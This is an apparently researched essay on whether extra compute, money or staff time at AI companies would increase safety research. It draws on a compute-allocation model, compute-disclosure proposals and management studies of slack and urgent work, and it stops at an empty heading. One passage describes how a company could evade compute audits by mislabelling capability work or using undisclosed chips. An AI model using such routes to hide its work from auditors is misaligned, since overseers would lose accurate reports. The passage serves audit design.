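Suppose a regulator wants more safety research but will let customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise receive over the 18 months. This value also varies with the square root of compute. Cutting customers' share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent reduces the value they receive to √(35.2/45), or about 88.5 percent, of what it was, the lowest the regulator will allow. Giving the freed compute to safety raises its share from 5 to 14.8 percent. With nearly three times the compute, learning speeds up to ½ + ½ × √(14.8/5),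 or 1.36 times its former rate, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

The regulator could instead leave customers at 45 percent and cut capability research to 40.7 percent. Customers would still lose, because better models would reach them later. If they had no use for the chips freed when capability research ends, their total loss would again be 11.5 percent.

| Who gives up compute | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Longest delay | Probability of catastrophe |
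|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (reference case) | 50% | 5% | 45% | None | 75% |
| Customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | None | 57.7% |
| Capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 1.2 months | 54.8% |

Taking compute from capability research reduces the risk slightly more, because safety researchers have longer to learn before each more capable model arrives. The company also spends more time at each dangerous level of capability, but in Gan's example the extra learning has the larger effect on risk.

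Whether customers lose less when safety compute comes from their share or from capability research depends on how many chips they could use once that research is finished. If they could use nearly all of them, each month of delay would deprive them of a large increase in service, so they would lose less by giving up some compute now. If they could use few more than they already have, they would lose little from a delay. In the reference case, taking a little more safety compute from customers is the better choice for them if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute, and taking it from capability research is better if they could use less.

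Where the extra safety compute should come from depends on how much capability research already gets, because a company that devotes most of its chips to research loses less time when it gives up one percent of them. Gan finds that if capability research gets more than 64 percent of compute, the extra safety compute should come from that research, no matter how much compute customers could use. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company should slow its capability work. But the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

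The square root is a less worrying assumption. Tadepalli uses a model in which research progress varies with compute to the power of 0.45, close to Gan's 0.5. Under Gan's other assumptions, the power would have to fall to about 0.31 before capability research became the cheaper source in every case.

Gan's results on timing are more relevant to promises to do safety work later. With the same allowance of 11.5 percent, a company could give safety about 26 percent of its compute at first and return to 5 percent once it was 30 percent of the way to the final level of capability. The probability of catastrophe would then be 52.1 percent, compared with 57.7 percent if it spread the extra compute evenly. Customers lose less when safety gets the extra compute early, because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips to share, and knowledge gained early reduces all of the later risk. OpenAI,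 at least as Leike described its plan, intended to use most of the compute late, once an automated researcher was ready to run. Gan assumes that safety researchers can use a sudden increase in compute well from the start, which Leike doubted in 2023.

The model also supports fixing the share that goes to safety before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Among the constant shares that Gan tested, a company that chose one without knowing this did almost as well as a company that knew, as long as safety work did not also speed up capabilities. When safety work did speed up capabilities, the difference between the two companies' probabilities of catastrophe reached 5.9 percentage points in the case where customers could use all the freed chips.

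All of these probabilities depend on assumed risks. The 75 percent starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that risk to 40 percent. If safety research is less productive than this, the extra compute would help much less. Starting from a 25 percent risk changes the size of the benefit but not whether customers or capability research should give up the compute. That choice depends more on how much customers value compute. If their losses grow faster than the square root implies as they give it up, taking compute from capability research can cause the smaller loss in every case.

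The company in Gan's model also has no aims of its own and does what the regulator decides. The model can therefore help a regulator or a willing company choose what share to give to safety, but it can't predict whether executives under pressure to deliver would stick to that share.

### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can check compute more easily than staff effort. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme, which is meant to verify that companies are slowing down.

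Under their scheme, a company logs every job that runs on its chips, along with the person responsible, the type of chip, the time and the code or data involved. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much compute stood idle. People and AI systems then sort the jobs, counting anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

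In an example disclosure from Dean and Larsen, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 19 percent to serving customers, and another 2 percent to customer traffic that the company also trains on. Classifiers that check for misuse use 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle. The remaining 4 percent goes to research that does not improve capabilities. This is about 6 percent of all research compute, which is close to Anthropic's own estimate for July.

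This last category could include routine tests of new models as well as safety research. As a partial remedy, the scheme would have companies describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the category, chosen in proportion to the compute they use, so that readers could judge how many were producing new knowledge.

A company could still cheat by labelling capability research as something else, or by running it on chips outside the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could defeat their basic method, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. An auditor could then confirm a large cut in capability research, such as the one from 66 to 20 percent in their example of pacing. But if the 6 percent is a share of all compute, it is larger than the entire 4 percent for research that does not improve capabilities, so the auditor could not tell whether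 safety research had doubled or disappeared.

Safety research may take a larger share of a company's researchers than of its chips, so staff and money need separate figures from compute. A company could report how many full-time researchers work mainly on safety, defined the same way each year, and how much it spends on them. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series about progress towards the company's charter, would be a natural place to publish them.

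A company would have to repeat the same measurement to test whether safety's share rises when resources grow. Anthropic's figure for July 2026 could be the baseline, since it predates both Amodei's call for pacing and the staff transfers that followed. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if the industry agrees to slow down. It said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company.

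## Whether spare money and spare time make firms more innovative

The AI companies' figures cover only a short period, but management researchers have studied spare resources in thousands of other firms since the 1960s. They disagree about whether a firm with more money or staff time than it needs will innovate more or waste the excess.

### Why firms keep spare resources

Richard Cyert and James March set out the case for slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers with different aims, who cooperate only if each gets enough of what they want. Slack is what the firm has left after giving them that. Suzuki notes in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (2013) that a firm would have no slack in conventional economic theory.

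Cyert and March argued that slack makes a firm more stable. In good years it absorbs the extra money, so managers raise their targets more slowly than profits would allow. In bad years they can cut the slack and still meet those targets. Whittle (2003), in *Human Resource Slack as an Antecedent to Instilling the Entrepreneurial Mindset*, cites a comparison in which bankrupt firms had less slack than similar firms that survived, though a firm may also use up its slack as it fails.

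Cyert and March say that the innovations slack pays for, which the firm could not otherwise afford, are those that "have strong subunit support". So a project still needs a department that wants it and will argue for it. A team that loses its main advocate, as Superalignment lost Sutskever, could easily miss out even in a rich company.

Agency theorists, who study conflicts between managers and shareholders, see slack as waste. In Suzuki's summary of their view, managers spend it on nice offices, excessive pay or unrelated lines of business, and shareholders struggle to stop them because budgets and audits work badly on money with no set purpose. Critics make the same complaint about research. They argue that slack weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful research and development (R&D), according to Nohria and Gulati (1997), in *What is the optimum amount of organizational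 slack?*

Suzuki doubts that shareholders are always good judges of what a firm should fund. This matters for safety research because a project that will never bring in revenue can look like a manager's indulgence even when it is worth doing.

### Too little slack and too much

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, suggested that slack helps innovation up to a point and then harms it. In their survey data from 264 departments of two multinational corporations, departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most.

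They attributed the shape to two effects. Slack lets people experiment with projects that might fail, which departments without slack discourage. But slack also weakens discipline, because managers with plenty to spend become complacent and control projects loosely.

A quadratic equation gives a curve of this kind. Let *S* be the percentage of a department's staff time that is spare, and let *I* be its innovation on some arbitrary scale:

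*I* = 10 + 1.2*S* − 0.04*S*²

The second term is the gain from experiments, which grows steadily with slack. The third is the loss from weaker discipline, which starts small and then grows faster than the gain. The numbers are invented.

| Spare staff time | Gain from experiments | Loss from weaker discipline | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| 10% | 12 | 4 | 18 |
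| 15% | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| 20% | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| 30% | 36 | 36 | 10 |

The slope of the curve is 1.2 − 0.08*S*. It reaches zero at *S* = 15, so innovation peaks when 15 percent of staff time is spare. Increasing spare time from 0 to 5 percent adds 5 to innovation, but increasing it from 10 to 15 percent adds only 1.

More generally, if the gain is *bS* and the loss is *cS*², innovation peaks at *b*/(2*c*). A department that got better at rejecting bad projects might halve *c* to 0.02. Its peak would then move to 30 percent, and innovation there would be 28. The best amount of slack therefore depends on how well managers choose projects.

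The inverted U could explain why other researchers have disagreed. Those who study firms with little slack would find that more of it helps, while those who study firms with a lot would find that more does harm. Suzuki's review lists results of both kinds. But it also cites researchers who argue that the relationship between slack and risk-taking is an upright U, and Suzuki finds it unclear why combining the two theories should produce one shape rather than the other.

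The survey covered only two corporations, which is limited evidence for a general law, however many departments they have. Also, if the same people rated both their department's slack and its innovation, cheerful respondents might have rated both highly. That would make innovation appear to rise with slack, though it would not obviously create a peak.

An AI company with plenty of cash and too few chips could be on both sides of the peak at once.

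### Tests on company accounts

Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, repeated the test with financial data instead of survey answers. They studied all US firms publicly traded between 1993 and 2011 and controlled for lasting differences between firms. They found a similar curve between financial slack and R&D spending, including during economic downturns.

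Malen studied 2,231 US manufacturers from 2000 to 2014, measuring spare staff as employees per dollar of sales and spare equipment as the value of plant and equipment per dollar of sales. A one-standard-deviation increase in spare staff was associated with a rise in R&D spending of half a percentage point of sales in the following year. For spare equipment, the rise was nearly one percentage point. The median firm spent 6.9 percent of its sales on R&D.

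Spare staff had a larger effect in firms that also had spare money. The same increase in spare staff went with a rise in R&D of 0.6 percentage points in firms with plenty of liquid assets relative to their short-term debts, but only 0.2 points in firms with few. Freeing up one resource may therefore achieve little if another is still short.

Malen modeled each extra unit of slack as having the same effect, so the results can't show whether too much slack does harm. Malen also excluded firms that spent more than half of their sales on R&D, which would rule out many young AI companies.

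Neither study settles whether slack causes firms to do more research. One difficulty is that Malen divided both slack and R&D by sales, so a fall in sales can make a firm appear to have more slack and to be trying harder to innovate. Suppose a firm has 500 employees, an R&D budget of $7 million and sales of $100 million. If sales fall to $80 million and the firm changes nothing else, its employees per million dollars of sales rise from 5 to 6.25, and its R&D rises from 7 to 8.75 percent of sales. Malen reduced this problem by measuring slack a year before R&D and adjusting for the firm's size, but a slump in sales can last longer than a year.

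Causation may also run the other way. A firm that plans a large research programme may hire people and raise money before the programme starts, so its accounts show slack first and R&D later. AI companies do this when they raise huge sums to train their next models. These studies compared each firm with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between firms, such as a cautious culture, but not for changes in a firm's plans.

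R&D spending is also a poor measure of innovation in this debate. Critics of slack say that rich firms waste money on research, and this measure would count the waste as innovation. *Does Slack Impact Innovation Productivity?* (2024) instead measured how much revenue 449 manufacturers gained from additional R&D over six years, with mixed results.

Better evidence would come from firms that received slack by accident. *Slack Time and Innovation* (Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues, 2018) reports that studies of such firms are rare. The main exception it cites is Natividad (2013), who studied firms whose projects had done unexpectedly well. These firms spent the money on more projects and tried to imitate what had made the first ones successful, but the imitations failed. ChatGPT was a similar unexpected success for OpenAI, and a company that behaved like Natividad's firms would have put the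 proceeds into more products.

### What students did with free time

Slack can be spare time as well as money. In *Informal slack in organisations*, McDonald interviewed people who worked on innovation in a variety of organisations and found that spare time mattered to them too. Time is also easier to study than money, because some people receive it on dates unrelated to their projects.

Agrawal and colleagues collected 165,410 projects that Americans had posted between April 2009 and April 2015 on Kickstarter, a website where people ask the public to fund projects such as films and gadgets. They compared the number of new projects in cities near 200 leading US colleges during break weeks and other weeks. Colleges take their breaks at different times, so the researchers could allow for the season and for each city's usual level of activity.

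The average city had 0.052 new projects a week, or about one every 19 weeks. A college break raised this by 0.024, or about 45 percent.

Several checks suggest that free time caused the increase. It appeared only in places with many students. When leading engineering schools were on break, people posted more technology projects but not more art projects, and the pattern reversed when art schools were on break. People also posted more projects on snow days, which students couldn't plan for. If the increase had come from students browsing the site and giving more, existing projects would also have raised more money during breaks, but they didn't.

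The extra projects varied widely in value, judged by how much money they raised, with more at the bottom, fewer just above it and more towards the top. Agrawal and colleagues explain this with a model in which a project's value is the quality of the idea, *q*, multiplied by the effort put into it, *e*. The innovator's net benefit is that value minus the burden of the effort, *ce*²/2, where *c* is higher when time is scarce. The best level of effort is therefore *e* = *q*/*c*, but every project needs some minimum effort to be worth posting.

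In their numerical example, *c* is 2 in a working week and 1 in a break, and the minimum effort is 3. An idea of quality 8 gets 4 units of effort in a working week, which makes it worth 32. In a break it gets 8 units and is worth 64. An idea of quality 2 would take more effort than it is worth in a working week, so the innovator drops it. In a break the innovator pursues it, which adds a project worth only 6.

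So free time improves good ideas but also lets through bad ones, some of which a stricter entry rule can remove. If the minimum effort in the example rises to 5, the innovator drops the idea of quality 2 even during a break, while the idea of quality 8 still gets its 8 units. Kickstarter tightened its entry rule in May 2012, when it began to require a working prototype for hardware and more information about the creators of design and technology projects. Afterwards, breaks brought relatively more projects with large funding goals in those two categories than in the others. LinkedIn screened its internal projects similarly. Executives first judged a prototype, and teams then had to show progress after 30 and 60 days to continue.

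Breaks also favoured complex projects, with complexity measured by the number of different skills the creators listed. Students were more likely to work on these in teams during a break, probably because they could find time to meet. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a company should give people long, uninterrupted blocks of free time that overlap with their colleagues'. In an earlier version of the paper, they stressed how much free time helps with mundane work such as planning, administration and promotion. Researchers may likewise have ideas under pressure but need a quiet month to test them and write them up.

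This is the strongest evidence that free time can cause innovation, but the students chose how to use their time, whereas a company's managers can reassign any hours they free. Most students also did not use the time for Kickstarter. The 45 percent increase comes to about 458 extra projects a year, from colleges with more than four million students.

### Free time at 3M and Google

Some companies let employees choose projects, as the students did. In 1948 the manufacturer 3M began letting employees spend 15 percent of their paid time on side projects, and the company credits this decision for the Post-it Note, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* In 1974 Art Fry, a 3M scientist, wanted a bookmark that would stay put in a hymnal, and he used an adhesive that his colleague Spencer Silver had developed several years earlier, according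 to Coding Horror's *Today is Goof Off at Work Day*.

3M's 15 percent figure was never exact. A 3M employee quoted in *Creative Slack* called it "essentially meaningless", because some technical staff spent much more time than that on their own projects and others spent none. The employee said the important thing was the message that the system had some slack in it. Whittle adds that the rule applied mainly to research and development staff, so 3M was giving free time to people whose job was already to invent things.

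Google's more generous rule let engineers spend 20 percent of their time on work of their own choosing. In 2006 Marissa Mayer, then a vice president, estimated that nearly half of the company's latest launches had come from ideas that began in this time (Stanford eCorner's *License to Pursue Dreams* (2006)). Lists of the rule's successes usually include Gmail, Google News and the advertising system AdSense.

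By 2013 Mayer was running Yahoo, and she told its staff that Google's 20 percent time was "really 120% time", according to Business Insider's *The truth about Google's famous '20% time' policy*. Both of Mayer's statements can be true, since engineers could have had the ideas for half of the launches while working extra hours. In *How Google Works*, Schmidt and Rosenberg also wrote that engineers often did this work on nights and weekends, though they could save up the time and use it all at once.

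Engineers gave mixed accounts. One told Quartz, in *Google engineers insist 20% time is not dead*, that using the time was "a losing move" in performance reviews, because an engineer needed another 20 percent to publicise the results. Another, quoted by InfoQ (2013), had turned one 20% project into a product and was working on a second. No manager had objected, but he or she agreed that the work took extra hours. A third, Colin McMillen, publicly disputed Mayer's account in 2015, citing his own experience (Search Engine Roundtable, *Googler Says He Does 20% Time, Not 120% Time*, 2015).

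According to *A quick look at 20% time*, a Google personnel executive estimated in 2015 that about 10 percent of employees used the scheme. If each of them took the full day each week, the scheme took up 2 percent of the company's staff time.

The Australian software company Atlassian kept better records. It set aside $1 million to cover six months of 20 percent time for more than 70 engineers, according to Stanford's *Innovation at Atlassian*, and then let the trial run for a year. Atlassian (2009) counted 248 days of work by 34 people, about 1.1 percent of its developers' time. The company thought the true figure could be two or three times higher. Developers said their biggest problem was finding the time, and many did not want to leave their colleagues with extra work.

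They still started at least 48 projects, and Atlassian put 16 of them into its products. Those 16 typically took one to five days of free time each. Once a developer had shown that an idea worked, a product manager usually adopted it, and the team did most of the remaining work in normal hours.

Atlassian's experience may explain how 2 percent of staff time could have led to many of Google's launches. The free time covered the idea and perhaps a prototype, and ordinary budgets covered the rest. *How Gmail Happened* (McCracken, 2014) reports that Gmail took almost three years to build. An engineer working on it one day a week for three years would have put in about 150 days, so most of the work must have been done outside the free time.

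Success stories are weak evidence that free-time rules work. People remember the Post-it Note but not the projects that failed, so the stories don't show how often free time led to anything or what it cost. 3M and Google also hired inventive people, some of whom would have pursued their ideas anyway, and nobody knows what the same staff would have made without the rules. To find out, a company would have to give free time to randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest. Few firms have kept free-time schemes for long, though short-term demands can end even a worthwhile scheme.

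Atlassian also tried to get people to use more of the time. Some teams began each new release with an "innovation week", in which everyone took free time together. Two of these weeks produced 12 features and improvements, according to Atlassian's *Innovation Week* (2012). Some were new features, such as file search, and others were modest repairs, such as reducing a database migration's memory use. Reserving the time clearly helped, but the product manager began the week by explaining the product strategy, and developers had to write down how their project would contribute to the product's or company's success.

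### Research that a firm cannot sell

The studies of company accounts measured R&D spending, Agrawal and colleagues measured the money projects raised, and Atlassian counted what went into its products. Firms usually spend on R&D to get something they can sell, so all three are largely measures of commercial innovation. Safety research can fully succeed without giving the company anything new to sell.

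This makes it harder to continue a safety project after the free time ends. A developer at Atlassian could spend three days on a prototype because a product manager was likely to take it over. A safety researcher who finds a promising way to detect deception in a model may need months of colleagues' time and a lot of compute to continue. A product team has a reason to provide these if the method also makes the model more useful to customers. Otherwise the researcher depends on a safety team with its own budget.

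Compute also limits what researchers can do in their spare time. *A quick look at 20% time* suggests that giving employees time for their own projects works best where equipment is too expensive for them to own but extra use costs the company little, as at 3M. AI researchers can't afford enough chips for a frontier model either, but the chips they would use at work are scarce.

The commercial measures could also miss some benefits of slack. Many safety researchers care about their subject whether or not it sells, and with a free month they might choose a neglected problem that no manager would approve. If they solved it, the result might not show up in any of these measures.

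## Why urgent work fills the time that is freed

Unlike students on a college break, who could spend the week however they liked, employees usually get spare hours while other work is waiting, and they tend to spend those hours on whatever is due soonest. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management scholars at MIT, spent years studying how urgent work displaces improvement work, such as maintaining machines, training staff and finding the causes of defects. Like safety research, improvement work may be very valuable, but no customer is waiting for it.

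### Two improvement efforts at one car maker

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compares two improvement efforts at a large US car maker, in a division that designed and made electronic components. One transformed the division's factories and the other barely changed how its engineers worked. The same executive led both, so leadership is unlikely to explain the difference.

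Before the first effort, managers judged factory supervisors daily on units produced per worker. Supervisors kept large stocks of half-finished parts so that a breakdown at one machine would not stop the next. The executive followed a sample product through a plant and found that it took 18 days to make, with workers adding value to it for only 0.5 percent of that time. The plants began to measure this percentage, which showed where parts sat waiting. At the pilot plant, production time fell by more than half in the first year. The division's average fell from about 15 days in 1988 to less than one day in 1995. The plants also needed so much less floor space that the company could do without two of five planned new facilities.

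The company then promoted the executive, who turned to product development and asked for a process that would increase output by 50 percent in two years. The new process required engineers to settle customers' requirements before starting detailed design, and to document each new technology and put it on a "bookshelf" of designs that later projects could reuse.

The engineers got these tasks on top of their usual ones. The first teams lacked computers powerful enough for the new design software, and the bookshelf was nearly empty. To meet their launch dates, they abandoned much of the new process. "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch," one engineer said. None of the engineers interviewed believed the effort had materially changed their job.

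Repenning and Sterman attribute the different results mainly to delays. Making a product never took more than a month, so the factories saw gains within a few months, before much else had changed. The gains also let them meet their production targets in fewer hours and spend more time on improvement. A development project took over three years. Engineers who followed the new process lost time immediately, and any benefit would have come years later, when changes in staff, technology and competition would have made it hard to trace to the process.

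The evidence comes from 64 interviews at one company, conducted after both efforts had ended. The researchers picked these two efforts because their results were so different. The efforts also differed in more than delay. The engineers in the second had inadequate computers and a very ambitious target, so it might have failed even if its benefits had come sooner.

### How managers misread the cause

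The engineers said they had no time for the new process, but the managers blamed a lack of discipline. One manager thought Western engineers resisted disciplined methods more than Japanese or German engineers did. Managers can easily make this mistake because a worker is standing next to the defective part, while the real cause may be a repair that someone skipped months earlier.

When managers mistakenly blame low output on slacking, putting pressure on staff can seem to prove them right. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) gives the example of a company that needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Managers think people are slacking and push them harder. Staff gain two hours by taking fewer breaks and take the other four from training and improvement work. Managers see six hours' worth of extra output and conclude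 that people had been wasting six hours a week, three times the true figure. When the lost training and improvement work later reduces output, managers assume staff are slacking again.

Many of the firms that Repenning and Sterman studied rewarded people for rescuing projects in trouble. Those people rose to senior jobs and tended to promote others like themselves. As a result, the managers who decided how to use spare time had often built their careers on urgent work.

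### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman call the resulting cycle a capability trap. A group's output depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, the usable work it does per hour. Capability declines unless people maintain it, because machines wear out and procedures become outdated.

The trap begins when output falls short of a target. Managers first ask people to work harder, and once staff have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance, training and experiments. Output rises at once because capability has not yet declined. Capability then declines over the following months, and output falls short again. The group now has less time for improvement than before and more reason to cut it further.

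The cycle can also run the other way. A group that improves its capability can meet its target in fewer hours and spend the hours saved on improving further. In the successful efforts that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often explicitly assigned the hours freed by productivity gains to more improvement work. But such efforts were exceptions in their more than a dozen case studies. In many other companies, managers responded to early gains by cutting staff or raising targets.

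### A team that gives up a fifth of its hours

A simple example shows why the first months are so discouraging. A team has 1,000 hours a month, and its ability starts at 1, meaning that it produces one unit per hour:

output = delivery hours × ability

Ability falls by 5 percent a month, but every 200 hours of improvement add 0.1 to it. If the team spends *h* hours on improvement this month, then

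next month's ability = 0.95 × this month's ability + 0.0005 × *h*

The table uses these invented numbers to compare three choices. The team can spend all its time on delivery, move a fifth of its hours to improvement for the whole year, or move them for three months and then return to full-time delivery.

| Month | Output with no improvement | Output with a fifth on improvement all year | Output with a fifth on improvement for three months |
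|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 950 | 840 | 840 |
| 3 | 903 | 878 | 878 |
| 4 | 857 | 914 | 1,143 |
| 5 | 815 | 948 | 1,085 |
| 6 | 774 | 981 | 1,031 |
| 7 | 735 | 1,012 | 980 |
| 8 | 698 | 1,041 | 931 |
| 9 | 663 | 1,069 | 884 |
| 10 | 630 | 1,096 | 840 |
| 11 | 599 | 1,121 | 798 |
| 12 | 569 | 1,145 | 758 |
| Whole year | 9,193 | 11,846 | 10,968 |

Until the fourth month, a team that works on improvement all year produces less than a team that does no improvement work. Its output does not return to 1,000 units until the seventh month, but by December it is twice the other team's.

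A team that stops its improvement work after three months at first produces more than it would have by continuing, but from the seventh month it produces less. Its output jumps to 1,143 in the fourth month, compared with 914 for a team that continued. A manager who reviewed the results after six months would probably conclude that the improvement work had been holding the team back.

If the target stays at 1,000 units, the team that continues can meet it in December with about 700 hours of delivery. That leaves 300 hours for other work, 100 more than it originally set aside. If its manager raises the target to 1,145 units, the team has to spend those extra 100 hours on delivery, even though it is far more productive than it was in January.

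The case for improvement also depends on how well it works. If 200 hours added only 0.05 to ability, the team would produce 800 units every month. It would take until the eleventh month to overtake the total output of a team that did no improvement, and its lead for the year would be only 4 percent.

Real plants have gone through a similar dip. At a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months of an improvement programme that began in 1994. The managers kept going because they had played a simulation game, developed at the chemical company Du Pont, in which costs first rise and then fall. Pump failures at the refinery fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. At Du Pont's own plants, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent where managers adopted the programme and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not.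 The managers who adopted it may already have been better, so the programme may not explain the whole gap.

Some improvements needed very little spare time. A team at the Lima refinery had known for eight years how to stop it burning off butane. When the team finally did the work, it took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Repenning and Sterman say the only obstacle had been the belief that there was no time or money for improvement. Freeing up two weeks would not have helped people who still believed that.

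### How firefighting spreads between products

The same thing can happen between successive products. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) defines "firefighting" as the unplanned use of developers and other resources to fix problems found late in a project. Its model draws on more than five years of research at US manufacturers.

In the model, a company launches one product a year, and each takes two years to develop. Staff spend the first year on the concept, which includes finding out what customers need and checking that the technology works. They spend the second year on design and testing. The company is therefore always designing one product while working on the concept for the next. If the design runs into trouble, managers move people to it from the concept work. The next product then enters design with more hidden problems, and fixing them takes people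 away from the product after that.

The company recovers if it still completes more than about 50 percent of its planned concept work in a year, and declines if it completes less. If it completes 60 percent in one year, it completes about 75 percent the next year and nearly all of it the year after. If it completes only 40 percent, the share falls to about 25 percent the next year and then towards zero.

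A temporary overload can therefore do permanent damage. In one simulation, the company gradually recovers from a 20 percent increase in workload that lasts one year, but never recovers from a 25 percent increase of the same length. The threshold depends on the model's assumptions, but the busier the company normally is, the smaller the shock it can recover from. Ford, an engineer at Texas A&M University, later extended the idea to single projects, which can also reach a point where rework overwhelms progress.

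### When a temporary easing is enough

In the firefighting model, a quiet period could also have a lasting effect if it lifts the share of concept work a company completes above a tipping point. Suppose a company has been completing 40 percent. If one quiet year raised that to 60 percent, the share would keep rising after the workload returned to normal, but if it reached only 45 percent, it would slide back. The tipping point is higher in a busier company, so the same quiet year might achieve nothing permanent there.

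My three-month example has no such tipping point, because the team goes back to full delivery whatever it has gained. Its ability is higher for a while and then decays. The benefit lasts only if the gains change how people use their time afterwards, which is most likely if results arrive before the quiet period ends and managers don't raise the target. A member of Du Pont's team warned, "As soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away". Company-wide cost cuts then reduced staff and limited the programme's growth.

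Postponing a launch may not ease the pressure. In the model by Repenning and colleagues, staff keep working on a postponed product until it launches, so the company has twice as much late-stage work the following year. An AI company that delays a model but keeps the dates of the models after it could have the same problem. It would free more time by cancelling a model or by moving all the later dates back too.

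Repenning and colleagues recommend keeping some staff unassigned, so that nobody has to be taken off early work to fix a late problem. They also want a fixed limit on the number of projects in detailed design, because they expect managers to make exceptions if they are allowed to. An AI company could similarly set exit criteria, as Anthropic did in 2026. These are conditions that a reassigned team must meet before it returns to its former work. A team with exit criteria keeps its time until it has results, whereas a team with only an end date may have to stop during the dip.

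### Why experience favours familiar work

Urgent work can crowd out exploration even in a company that learns carefully from its results. March argued that this happens because exploration, such as basic research, has slow and uncertain returns that often benefit a different part of the organization. A team that refines an existing product soon finds out what worked and gets better at it, and each success makes unfamiliar work less attractive by comparison. March concluded that this kind of learning can be effective in the short run but "self-destructive in the long run".

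If March is right, even a careful, far-sighted manager who divides spare hours according to past results will give research too little time. Those results will include clear gains from refining products and few from research, partly because the research hasn't had time to produce them.

March also notes that theories of decision-making commonly assume people search for alternatives when results fall below their target and search less when results are slightly above it. A successful launch could therefore leave a company with more time for research but less desire to do it. Research on slack predicts that spare capacity leads to more search, at least up to the point where extra slack starts to do harm. Both effects may be real, because a company that has just met its targets has the resources to explore, but its managers no longer have an urgent problem pushing them to do so.

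March found another reason to be patient in a computer simulation. An organization's shared beliefs came closest to the truth when it learned quickly from its members but they adopted its beliefs slowly. When members adopted the beliefs quickly, everyone soon agreed, and the organization had nobody left to learn from. If the same is true of AI companies, engineers who move to a safety team may contribute more when they have time to question its assumptions before adopting them.

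### Rewards for work that managers can measure

Pay and promotion can also lead people to spend spare time on urgent work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. Teachers, for example, prepare pupils for tests and encourage curiosity, but test scores measure only the first. Critics of bonuses for high scores argue that teachers will neglect what the tests don't measure.

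In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model workers who are happy to work up to some limit without extra pay and don't mind which task they do. If the limit is 40 hours a week, a worker on a fixed salary will split those hours however the employer asks. But if the employer adds even a small bonus for the measurable task, the worker spends every hour on that task. So when the other task is essential, the employer does better to pay a fixed salary with no bonus.

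If a worker gets a bonus for a measurable task and neglects another, freeing up ten hours would not help the neglected task, because the worker would earn more by spending those hours on the measurable one. Google's 20 percent time seems to have had a mild version of this problem. Engineers had permission to explore but, by one account, got little reward for it in performance reviews.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite indirect evidence. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople when individual sales were hard to measure, and to use independent agents otherwise. Managers of restaurants owned by McDonald's or Burger King typically had no explicit bonuses, while franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales. Franchisees also had a stake in their restaurant's future value. The theory explains both patterns, though companies may have had other reasons for them.

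Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, which is an argument for a separate safety team. OpenAI had decent reasons for spreading its safety staff among other teams, but a researcher whose manager has a launch to deliver may end up doing whatever helps the launch. The case for separating the tasks is weaker if one makes the other easier, because a bonus for the first then encourages both. For example, interpretability research that also helps engineers debug a product might benefit from a product bonus.

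### The pull of a deadline

People can be drawn to urgent tasks even when they would gain more by ignoring the deadlines. Doing urgent work first is often sensible, since the reward may be more certain and the important work can wait. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments testing whether people also favour urgent tasks without such reasons.

In one experiment, 124 participants chose between writing a product review that earned three chocolates and one that earned five. Some had no deadlines. Others had ten minutes to finish the three-chocolate review and 24 hours to finish the other. With these deadlines, 31 percent chose the smaller reward, the Press Herald reported. Without them, about 13 percent did, according to the marketing newsletter Why We Buy.

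Most people still chose five chocolates, and executives presumably think more carefully about a research budget than participants did about chocolate. But the effect of urgency was stronger in people who felt busy, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Staff used to constant launches may therefore keep choosing small urgent tasks for some time after the pressure eases.

A distant deadline can also make a task seem harder. In *The Mere Deadline Effect*, Zhu, Bagchi and Hock (2019) found this even when the length of the deadline had nothing to do with the task. In three of the experiments, on tasks such as planning for retirement or organising a party, people with longer deadlines also committed more time and money. The effect was weaker when the task had a clear procedure or people had done similar work before.

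Much safety research is new and has no clear procedure, so a year of free time could make it look more daunting. A team could divide the year into well-defined experiments with near deadlines, which would give the research some of the urgency of a launch. But the team might then avoid questions that would take more than a few weeks to study.

### How well this fits AI companies

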